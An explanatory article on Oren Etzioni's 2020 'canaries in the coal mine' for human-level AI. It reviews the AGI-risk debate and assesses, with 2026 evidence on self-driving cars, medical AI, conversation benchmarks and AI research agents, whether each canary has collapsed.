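# Oren Etzioni's "canaries in the coal mine" for progress toward artificial general intelligence

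## What did Etzioni propose in 2020?

Oren Etzioni's "canaries in the coal mines of AI" are four achievements that, in his view, would give early warning that artificial intelligence (AI) was nearing human level. He proposed them in "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", an essay that MIT Technology Review published on 20 February 2020, according to the Allen Institute for AI's *News Articles*. The name refers to the caged canaries that miners took underground because poisonous gas overcame the birds before it overcame people. Etzioni's canaries were machines that formulate their own learning problems, cars that drive themselves as well as people do, AI doctors, and programs that can hold a substantive conversation. A canary "collapses" when its achievement arrives, and Etzioni argued that worry about machines taking over was premature until one did.

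In 2020 Etzioni was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. He had led it since it opened in 2014 and had been a professor of computer science at the University of Washington since 1991, according to his biography in the University of Waterloo's *Semantic Scholar, NLP, and the Fight Against COVID-19*. Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, a 2016 interview with Etzioni, reports that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up the institute partly to counter the idea that AI could threaten the human race. Etzioni therefore wrote both as a working researcher and as the head of an organisation with a position on that question.

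Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. In that interview, Etzioni described it as the human ability to "both play Go and cross the street and make a decent omelet". In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2014) use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". They explain that people tend to discuss human-level AI and superintelligence together because a machine of roughly human ability might build a better one, which might build a better one still. On that view, a warning of human-level AI would also warn of superintelligence.

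### The argument he was joining

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that such a machine could do catastrophic harm and that people should start work on the problem well in advance. Etzioni first responded in the online magazine Backchannel in December 2014, writing that the alarm "equates intelligence with autonomy". He thought a program with its own purposes was as unlikely as a calculator that picks its own sums. He also pointed out that the software of the day could not pass a fourth-grade science test, according to excerpts in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, a post by his university department, UW CSE.

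The essay quickly drew objections. When SeekingEternity (2014), in *[link] Etzioni*, shared it on the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that a machine need not invent goals to be dangerous, because the goals people give it would be enough. Etzioni later gave a good example of this himself. In a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni (2017), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, still held that intelligence and autonomy are separate. His examples were drunk teenagers, who have plenty of autonomy but little intelligence, and the Go program AlphaGo, which is the reverse. But he also imagined telling a digital assistant to free up space on his hard drive, which it does by deleting a dataset that took years to assemble. His remedies were common sense, which no machine then had, and an "Off" switch that no machine could defeat.

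Etzioni also challenged predictions of when AGI would arrive. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom had asked people working in AI when machines would match an ordinary person's performance in most jobs. The median answers were 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, according to Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. Walsh also explains why the sample may have been unrepresentative. Of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, and specialists in that area might well expect early success. Only 29 came from a list of the field's 100 most cited authors.

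Etzioni ran his own poll in March 2016, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for sustained contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the wording and the results. Etzioni quoted the definition of superintelligence from Bostrom's book, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the figures that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

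In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same magazine, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the headline went well beyond the question. Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Etzioni had treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and they wrote that by this reasoning one should ignore climate change too. Bostrom's case also didn't need an early date, since he had expressly declined to predict one. They suggested that the same data could have been reported under the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

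Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument in this exchange. Etzioni also made a mistake they did not mention. He told Scientific American that he had asked the Fellows when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense", which is human-level AI. His question was actually about something much smarter than the best human brains, so a Fellow who expected human-level AI within 25 years could still have ticked "more than 25". Etzioni's hunch about sampling held up, though. Early in 2017 Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's question to 200 authors from general AI conferences and got a median of 2061 for a 50% chance, two decades later than theirs. Walsh thought the answers in Etzioni's own survey were too coarse and its question too ambiguous to support many conclusions.

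In his reply to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. A poll about dates is weak data, and within a year he suggested another kind. In Xconomy's *Etzioni on A.I. Hype, Reality, Lifesaving Potential, and More* (2017), an interviewer asked him whether any threshold tasks would suggest that general AI was getting closer. "I like to call that the canary in the coal mine for A.I.", Etzioni replied, and named a much better understanding of language and good marks on standardized school tests. He also discussed cars and doctors in the interview, but not as canaries. He described cars as a way for AI to save lives, and being a doctor as a job that machines were a very long way from taking over.

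### From dates to signs

Etzioni explained his motive for the 2020 essay that October, in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), a conversation with John Etchemendy, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. He was tired of the "speculative back and forth" in which he would say human-level AI was far off, someone else would say it could happen in five years, and neither could prove it. He wanted "trip wires" that anyone could watch. If they went off, AI was closer than people thought, and if they did not, the danger stayed hypothetical, "decades, maybe even centuries out".

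The essay opens with Bostrom's book and with *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, then sets their speculation aside for what Etzioni calls a more concrete and empirical question: what would alert us that superintelligence is around the corner? A LessWrong post, *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy ..."*, reproduces the full text with a critic's remarks between the paragraphs. The critic's first remark is that Etzioni was speculating as well. People can observe, at least roughly, whether a canary has collapsed. But Etzioni was also predicting that these particular achievements will come before human-level AI, and by a useful margin, and he offered no history of other technologies to support that prediction.

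### What he ruled out

Etzioni rejected the Turing test, the best-known test in the field, because he wanted intermediate milestones. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. Etzioni thought that if a machine passed, human-level AI would already have arrived, so the test would give no early warning. He added that many computer scientists expect superintelligence to follow quickly after that.

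Etchemendy objected that programs had done well on the Turing test through tricks such as changing the subject, so a pass might show very little. Etzioni agreed about the test as people usually run it, but told Stanford HAI that he had a stricter version in mind. He would first give the machine the full SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay questions, and only then chat about films and the weather. His exclusion of the Turing test makes sense only if the test is this strict.

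He ruled out games for a different reason. By 2020 programs had beaten strong human players at Go, poker and the video game Quake III. Etzioni called AlphaGo's 2016 defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol, which many people took as a landmark, "a human victory", because engineers at DeepMind, the Google laboratory that built AlphaGo, had framed the problem and designed the solution. The machine "merely ran the algorithm". As evidence, he cited how poorly such successes carried over to other tasks. AlphaZero, a successor that taught itself world-class Go in hours, had not broadened its scope much since 2017, and moving from one narrow challenge to the next still took people years of work.

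### The four canaries

The first canary, **formulating learning problems**, follows from that complaint about games. Etzioni thought "machine learning" was a misnomer, like saying that baby penguins know how to fish. Adult penguins catch the fish, digest it and regurgitate it into the chicks' beaks, and scientists and engineers spoon-feed AI in much the same way. In his 2017 lecture, he gave the example of a program that tells cats from dogs. People decide on the categories, collect the pictures and label each one before an algorithm looks for statistical patterns that will predict the label of a new picture. He called the algorithm's step "the last mile" of learning.

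Etzioni's essay gives the example of a teenager who handles every step of learning to drive. The teenager starts with a motive (independence from parents), makes a plan (driver's education and weekend practice), and then sets a specific target, better parallel parking. The teenager gathers data and labels it, noticing that the angle was wrong this time, and takes in what the instructor said about the side mirrors. Etzioni wrote that machines could not even remotely replicate any of this. The canary would collapse when machines achieved the "automatic formulation of learning problems". He was more specific with Etchemendy, saying that the program would have to decide what to learn, label the data, and formulate the loss function, which is the formula for the error score that training is meant to minimize.

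The LessWrong critic countered with GPT-2, a language model whose developers had given it a vast amount of internet text and very little else. This answers part of the penguin comparison. A model that learns by predicting the next word needs nobody to label its data, because the correct word is already in the text. But people had still chosen next-word prediction as the task, and therefore the measure of success. The critic acknowledged this, agreed that this was a real canary, and guessed that it would probably survive another ten years.

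**Self-driving cars.** Etzioni argued that driving was harder than anything AI had yet managed, because a car must make life-and-death decisions in real time, in an unpredictable physical world full of other drivers and pedestrians. Systems could still fail catastrophically in unusual situations, such as when a person in a wheelchair crosses the street. He thought society should deploy limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduce accident rates, and told Stanford HAI that this was a moral imperative, given some 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States. But his canary requires "human-level driving", so a fleet could save many lives on the roads that suit it without meeting that threshold. Etzioni did not specify which roads or weather a car must handle, or which human drivers it must equal.

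**AI doctors.** Software could already analyse medical images with superhuman accuracy, but Etzioni considered that a narrow part of a doctor's job. An AI doctor would also have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, so it would need to understand people and language as well as medicine. This canary would collapse only if AI came close to human doctors "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances". Etzioni did not mention physical examination or surgery, though his list of duties ends with "and more".

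Etzioni recognized that this sounded like the Turing test, but he said it differed because the doctor need not fool a patient into thinking it is human. That difference doesn't address his reason for excluding the Turing test, which was that a pass would mean human-level AI had already arrived. A machine that could handle whatever a doctor encounters would also be most of the way to human-level AI, so this canary would probably give the shortest warning of the four.

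**Conversation.** Etzioni ruled out the full Turing test as a canary but thought limited versions of it could serve as one. A few minutes with voice assistants such as Alexa or Google Home showed how little they understood of language or the world. AI could not handle basic questions such as whether a jumbo jet will fit through a window. When Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy would not fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what he should do, Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." He had modelled the sentence on the Winograd schemas of the computer scientist Hector Levesque, which contain an ambiguous pronoun (here, "it") that only everyday knowledge can resolve.

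Etzioni used the trophy only as an illustration. The canary would collapse only if Alexa could hold "a substantive dialogue on a rich topic", which requires much more than working out what a pronoun refers to but much less than passing the examination he described to Etchemendy. He did not specify a length or topic for the conversation.

### How much the list can bear

Etzioni called his list of canaries "illustrative rather than comprehensive". He thought the four had breadth in common. He described the AI of 2020 as "idiots savants", each built separately for one narrow task, and thought the versatility of a five-year-old child was decades away. The canaries would mark "inflection points" for the whole field. He wrote of "a canary" collapsing, in the singular, so one would be enough. He expected that there would then be "ample time" to design off-switches and settle what AI must never do.

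Because the list is illustrative, it is better at warning that human-level AI is near than at showing that it is distant. If any of the four canaries collapses, that is a warning even if the list is incomplete. Their survival shows that human-level AI is distant only if nothing missing from the list could have given the warning first, which Etzioni did not claim. Yet he cited their survival to show "how far we are from human-level AI". In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone later proposed a more systematic way to choose canaries. They would ask experts to name milestones in AI progress and map which depend on which, then keep as canaries the milestones that underpin several others.

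## Have self-driving cars and AI doctors reached the level he described?

Etzioni's threshold for both cars and doctors required a machine to handle the whole job, including the unusual parts. This is easier to check for driving than for medicine, because driverless taxis have carried the public since 2020 and American regulators require their operators to report crashes.

### Driverless services in late 2026

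Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that they completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone in September, or about 51,000 a day. The service is still growing, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that took about a week in October.

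Other operators are harder to judge. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the car to monitor the software, and Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in China that October. Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, but its American competitors do not, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's research summary *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Outsiders need that mileage to calculate how often a company's cars crash.

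Waymo's cars still need human help. Between July and September, remote workers helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, which Hubbard puts at 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. The workers supply information about a confusing scene, but the car still does the driving. Waymo therefore reasonably calls the system autonomous, and an outside audit agreed. Still, a person who drove 12,000 miles a year and needed help at that rate would ask for it about 59 times a year.

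### Do they crash less than people?

On city streets, self-driving cars have reached the level Etzioni described. The best study comes from the Insurance Institute, which is independent of Waymo but had to use the company's mileage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024. They left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

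It was hard to decide what counts as a crash. Companies running driverless cars had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report a dented bumper. So the researchers read each incident report and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted the "maybe" cases against the driverless cars.

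That left Waymo with 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Crashes that injured someone were 81% less frequent. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little, its rate was 3% higher. Waymo cars hardly ever rear-ended another vehicle. Other drivers rear-ended them more often, though still less often than human drivers rear-ended one another.

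Some of the injury figure has nothing to do with driving skill, because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty and there were fewer people to hurt. The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that driving better than people actually do is different from driving better than a person could. Neither point comes close to explaining a two-thirds reduction in crashes of all severities.

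Waymo's own comparison covers more than five times the distance and more recent software. It adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where the cars drive. Over the 271.3 million miles, the company reports 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, or about 3 where average drivers would have had about 58. It also reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. The pedestrian figure is encouraging for Etzioni's example of a catastrophic failure, in which a car meets a person in a wheelchair, although Waymo does not report wheelchair users separately.

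### How many miles would show that they kill fewer people?

Deaths are so rare that even these distances may not settle the matter. If a fleet has fatal crashes at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *N* miles without one is about *e*^(−*rN*), which falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. So if the fleet has driven *N* miles with no fatal crash, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*N*.

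The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated the US rate for 2024 at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*N* equal to that rate gives

*N* = 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles.

A fleet would have to drive this far without a fatal crash to show that it is no worse than the average American driver. If the national rate fell to 1.1, the distance would rise to about 273 million miles.

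Waymo's total is about that large, but the calculation assumes no fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. The Waymo was not at fault, but a fair comparison has to count the crash because the statistics for human drivers also include drivers who were not at fault. One fatal crash raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 395 million miles.

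How far a fleet must drive to show it is as safe as people also depends on the comparison group. On the city streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes, or 2.2 for every 100 million miles. That rate is higher than the national figure partly because it counts every driver in a fatal crash rather than every death. A fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study, but this is weak evidence because people driving the same 50 million miles would have had only about one. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.

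All of this assumes that the driver and the roads stay the same as the miles build up, but Waymo keeps changing its software and adding cities, and it pools the results. Its record on serious injuries is still good reason to expect fewer deaths on the streets it serves, though it is much weaker evidence about roads where Waymo has never driven.

### Closed lanes, school buses and police officers

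Waymo's worst problems in 2026 came from situations that barely affect crash rates. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars sometimes drove past these buses and continued to do so after a software update and a recall of 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

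Waymo's cars did worse on freeways. The company suspended freeway rides in May because its cars had been entering closed construction zones. In June it filed a recall that described more than a dozen such incidents, and it resumed freeway rides at the end of July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways everywhere.

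Two recalls followed later that month, each covering all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, explains that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Waymo responded to the freeway problem by keeping its cars off freeways, but it had no remedy yet for the hand-signal problem.

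Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents covered by the recall, so these incidents would not have worsened its injury record. I would therefore not treat a low crash rate as a measure of human-level driving.

A company can keep its crash rate down by withdrawing its cars from roads that its software handles badly. This is sensible for safety, but it leaves the harder driving to people.

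Some limits on Waymo's service come from outside its software. A driverless taxi needs a permit, someone to accept liability, and enough paying customers. In August California's regulator approved service across 18 counties, but Waymo said it would expand gradually. According to Hubbard, nearly half of its miles in the state between July and September carried no passenger, and empty miles cost money. So Waymo's absence from a town is poor evidence that its cars could not drive there. Its withdrawal from freeways is better evidence of a software limit, because it followed repeated driving errors that earlier fixes had not corrected.

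Whether this canary has collapsed depends on what "human-level driving" means. Waymo reached that level on city streets if it means driving more safely than people inside a mapped service area, but no one has built a car that can drive wherever a person can. The Insurance Institute classes Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means they can drive themselves under certain conditions. It says that Level 5 cars, which would need no human under any conditions, do not exist. Waymo's comparison also includes no city with appreciable snowfall.

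Etzioni's essay supports the second reading, because it treats safer but limited cars as falling short of the canary. By that criterion, self-driving cars have not reached the level he described. Many people cannot drive in snow either, but an ordinary licence holder in Phoenix or San Francisco is expected to use the freeway, stop for a school bus and obey a police officer.

### What AI doctors can do

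In 2017 Etzioni told Xconomy that he could believe a claim about AI if it involved a narrow decision and plenty of data, but that he grew more sceptical as the task became more complex. Diagnosis from a single image is a narrow decision, whereas the AI doctor in his canary would have to interview patients, consider complications, consult colleagues and cope with the unexpected.

Google's AMIE, a language model built for medical conversation, can conduct the patient interview. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients in 159 scenarios and chat by text with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians, without knowing which. AMIE diagnosed more accurately, and specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. The actors preferred it on 25 of 26 measures, including some on bedside manner. However, the format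 favored AMIE, because doctors rarely work by text chat and could not see or examine the patients.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO handles the next step, deciding what information to gather. In the test described in an earlier account, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* by Nori and colleagues (2025), the program receives a short description of a patient and has to ask questions and order tests before it commits to a diagnosis. MAI-DxO has a language model play a panel of doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis while another monitors the cost. The physicians in that version had no reference materials and diagnosed only 20% of the cases correctly.

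*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a fairer comparison, which Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Generalist physicians, now allowed to use reference materials, diagnosed 36% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while MAI-DxO diagnosed 83%. Microsoft AI also reports that the AI diagnosed 80% of more typical emergency cases and the physicians 47%. This may be the more informative result, because a generalist would normally refer a patient with a very hard case to a specialist. But all the cases were simulations, in which questions get answers and tests get results. The AI's panel is also a poor substitute for consulting colleagues, since one model plays every role and no outside specialist contributes.

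### From simulated patients to real ones

Real patients leave things out, misunderstand questions and have problems that test scenarios don't include. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their decisions during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how many patients later said they felt better. The study is good evidence that AI can help clinicians with real patients, but it cannot show how the AI would perform alone because a clinician was in charge of every visit.

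AI already does some medical work on its own, within tight limits. In January 2026 Utah allowed software from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each renewal. The programme excluded controlled substances, and doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

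This was a large legal step, since only licensed people had been allowed to prescribe, but a small medical one, because the patient already has a diagnosis and a drug that a doctor chose. Permission to practise is therefore a poor guide to ability. A state can license software for a job far easier than a doctor's, and a much more capable system can go unused because no law allows it to prescribe, no insurer will cover it or no hospital will pay for it.

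AI has progressed much further on Etzioni's list than he expected in 2017. In simulations, it now interviews patients and diagnoses them better than the physicians it was compared with. But Etzioni asked for a system that can handle most of a doctor's work, including unexpected situations. No trial has yet shown one system doing that with real patients and no doctor in charge, so by his criterion the AI doctor canary has not collapsed either, though it is closer to collapsing than the driving canary.

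## Can AI converse and formulate its own learning problems?

AI can now hold the kind of conversation Etzioni described. Whether it also formulates its own learning problems depends on how much of the work people are allowed to do first. AI has progressed further in conversation and machine-learning research, which can take place entirely on a computer, than in driving and medicine, where it has to cope with real roads and real patients.

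### The trophy and the carry-on

The question that Alexa failed to answer was almost a decade old. Hector Levesque's 2011 paper on Winograd schemas included a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because "it's too large". Here "it" is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" becomes the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why the sentences come in pairs. A program that always picks the nearer noun will get one sentence right and the other wrong, so it will do no better than guessing. Only the swapped word determines the answer, and Levesque thought that using it required common sense about how objects fit inside one another.

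He also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. A sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus "because it was going so fast" would not qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

The test was hard at first. Six programs entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best answered 58% of the questions correctly. Language models then improved quickly. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) lists a score of 70.7% for GPT-2 on the standard set of 273 questions. The paper's own system, an existing language model called RoBERTa trained further on about 40,000 similar questions, scored 90.1%. People scored 92.1% in one study and 96.5% in another.

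Sakaguchi and colleagues worked at Etzioni's own institute and thanked him for his feedback. Kocijan and colleagues date the 90.1% score to November 2019, three months before his essay, so his example was out of date when he published it. He put the question to Alexa, a poor guide to what research systems could do, and wrote that "AI" could not understand the meaning of "it". A system at his institute could already work out what about nine in ten such pronouns meant.

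His colleagues had doubts about the score. In one standard question, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program can answer correctly just because people often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. An earlier study found word associations like this in about 13.5% of the questions.

Sakaguchi and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They paid people online to write tens of thousands of new questions, then used simple statistical classifiers to discard those with patterns that gave away the answer. On the remaining questions, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. GPT-4 later reached 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

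Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, helped write *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. The paper accepts that machines had largely beaten the challenge but denies that this gave them common sense. One problem was that language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the answers, and articles had cited the trophy sentence hundreds of times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of question without solving the problem of understanding.

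A single test is an unreliable canary because engineers can build a system that passes it without having the ability it was meant to measure. Etzioni's actual canary, a substantive conversation, is much harder to prepare for.

### Passing for human

In the three-party version of the Turing test, an interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the human. Interrogators who cannot tell them apart will choose the machine about half the time, so the pass mark is 50%. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time in five-minute conversations.

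The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), gives results for 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports the results of 15-minute conversations that Jones and Bergen later ran with another 205 people. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

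| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 17% |
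| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |

The bottom two rows are a good reason not to treat this as a test of intelligence. GPT-4o can discuss almost any subject, yet it did slightly worse than ELIZA, which follows a few rules for turning what people type into replies. Another reason is that the interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

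Etzioni would not have accepted this as a proper test. He told Stanford HAI in October 2020 that the Turing test as people usually ran it was "a test of human gullibility", a phrase he credited to the journalist John Markoff. Bergen reached a similar view after running his own experiments, saying in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

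### School tests and the SAT

Etzioni's more methodical version of the Turing test would begin with the SAT. In October 2020 he said that nobody should rely on GPT-3 to take that exam. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gives GPT-4's scores as 710 out of 800 for reading and writing and 700 out of 800 for mathematics, which put it in roughly the top tenth of test-takers.

Etzioni also wanted AI to answer the essay questions. The SAT had dropped its essay for most students by then, but OpenAI gave GPT-4 the writing section of the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 6, about average.

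He also wanted the program to make the same mistakes as people, a requirement that has aged badly. By 2025 this meant that a model had to withhold some of its knowledge, so a strict Turing test of a current model would partly measure how well it imitates human ignorance. One of Jones and Bergen's interrogators, for example, identified the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know."

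In 2017, Etzioni told Xconomy that good marks on standardized tests were one of his canaries, and he mentioned his institute's program Aristo. In September 2019, the institute announced that Aristo had correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam. The essay, published five months later, included neither school tests nor Aristo.

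By his 2017 criterion, a canary had arguably collapsed before he published the list. He may have concluded that multiple-choice science tests were too narrow to be a warning, which would have been reasonable given what happened to Winograd schemas, but he should have explained this. He did not mention in the essay that he had already dropped one sign after a machine achieved it. In October 2020 he proposed another, harder standardized test.

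The conversation canary has collapsed. AMIE's patient interviews, described in the previous section, are substantive dialogues on a rich topic, and people now discuss law, history or their own research with general-purpose models. The collapse is hard to date because Etzioni gave no threshold, but GPT-4's release in March 2023 is a reasonable choice.

Etzioni's canary requires only a conversation, which people can observe, so it can collapse even if these models still don't understand what they say. Etzioni made that objection to GPT-3, which he thought could not understand even one sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. The canary's collapse was less dramatic than the word suggests. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI recalled that daily life carried on much as before when the popular idea of the Turing test went "whooshing by".

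### What a machine does when it learns

The persona results are also relevant to the remaining canary, whether AI can formulate its own learning problems. Bergen pointed out that the models could appear human but were less able to work out what that required, so a person had to tell them. Etzioni had the same complaint about machine learning in general. He considered this canary probably the most interesting of his set, and Etchemendy told him it was "the very best".

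A formula shows which part of learning he thought machines did. Suppose a program has to tell cats from dogs. It has *n* example pictures, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and their correct labels, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Training means choosing a function *f* from a family *F* to minimise the average loss:

(1/*n*) × [*L*(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *L*(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

*F* might contain every version of a neural network that can be made by changing its numerical settings. *L* is the loss function, which scores each answer. A common choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the program gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 if *p* is 90% and about 2.3 if *p* is 10%.

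In Etzioni's account, people chose *F*, *L*, the pictures and the labels. They had also decided that telling cats from dogs was worth doing, a decision that is not part of the formula. The machine did the minimising, which Etzioni calls the "last mile".

The choices made before a program minimises its loss can matter more than the minimising. In a program that looks for tumours, for example, the loss should penalise a missed tumour more than a false alarm, and someone has to decide how much more. If the loss is wrong, the program will still perform badly even if it minimises that loss perfectly.

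### The learner driver as a researcher

In Etzioni's example, a teenager learning to drive handles all of these steps. The table gives the machine learning equivalent of each step and shows who usually does it at a leading AI company in late 2026.

| Learner driver | Machine learning | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Wants independence from parents | Decide what the research is for | People |
| Plans lessons and weekend practice | Decide which experiments to run | Agents on some projects, within an aim that people set |
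| Decides to improve parallel parking | Choose a specific task and the loss *L* | Agents or people |
| Notices that the angle was wrong | Collect and label the data | Agents or people |
| Uses the instructor's advice about mirrors | Use background knowledge and results to revise *F*, *L* or the data | Agents or people |
| Practises until the errors shrink | Minimise the average loss | Machines, as in 2020 |

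An agent here is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. Agents can do several of the jobs that Etzioni reserved for people.

Writing a loss function is an early example of AI formulating a learning problem. In *Eureka* (Ma et al., 2023), GPT-4 wrote reward functions, which are like loss functions except that training aims to maximize them. GPT-4 read a description of a simulated robot's task, wrote some reward functions, and revised them based on how well the robot learned with each one. Its reward functions worked better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. But GPT-4 formulated only part of the problem, because people had chosen the tasks and decided how to measure final success.

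### Who set the goal?

The evidence from 2026 covers much more of the research process. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures cover tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to the agents, so the researchers set the goals.

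In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". The name fits, since an intern mostly works on problems that someone else has chosen. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treated this as more than a minor step. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that he called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

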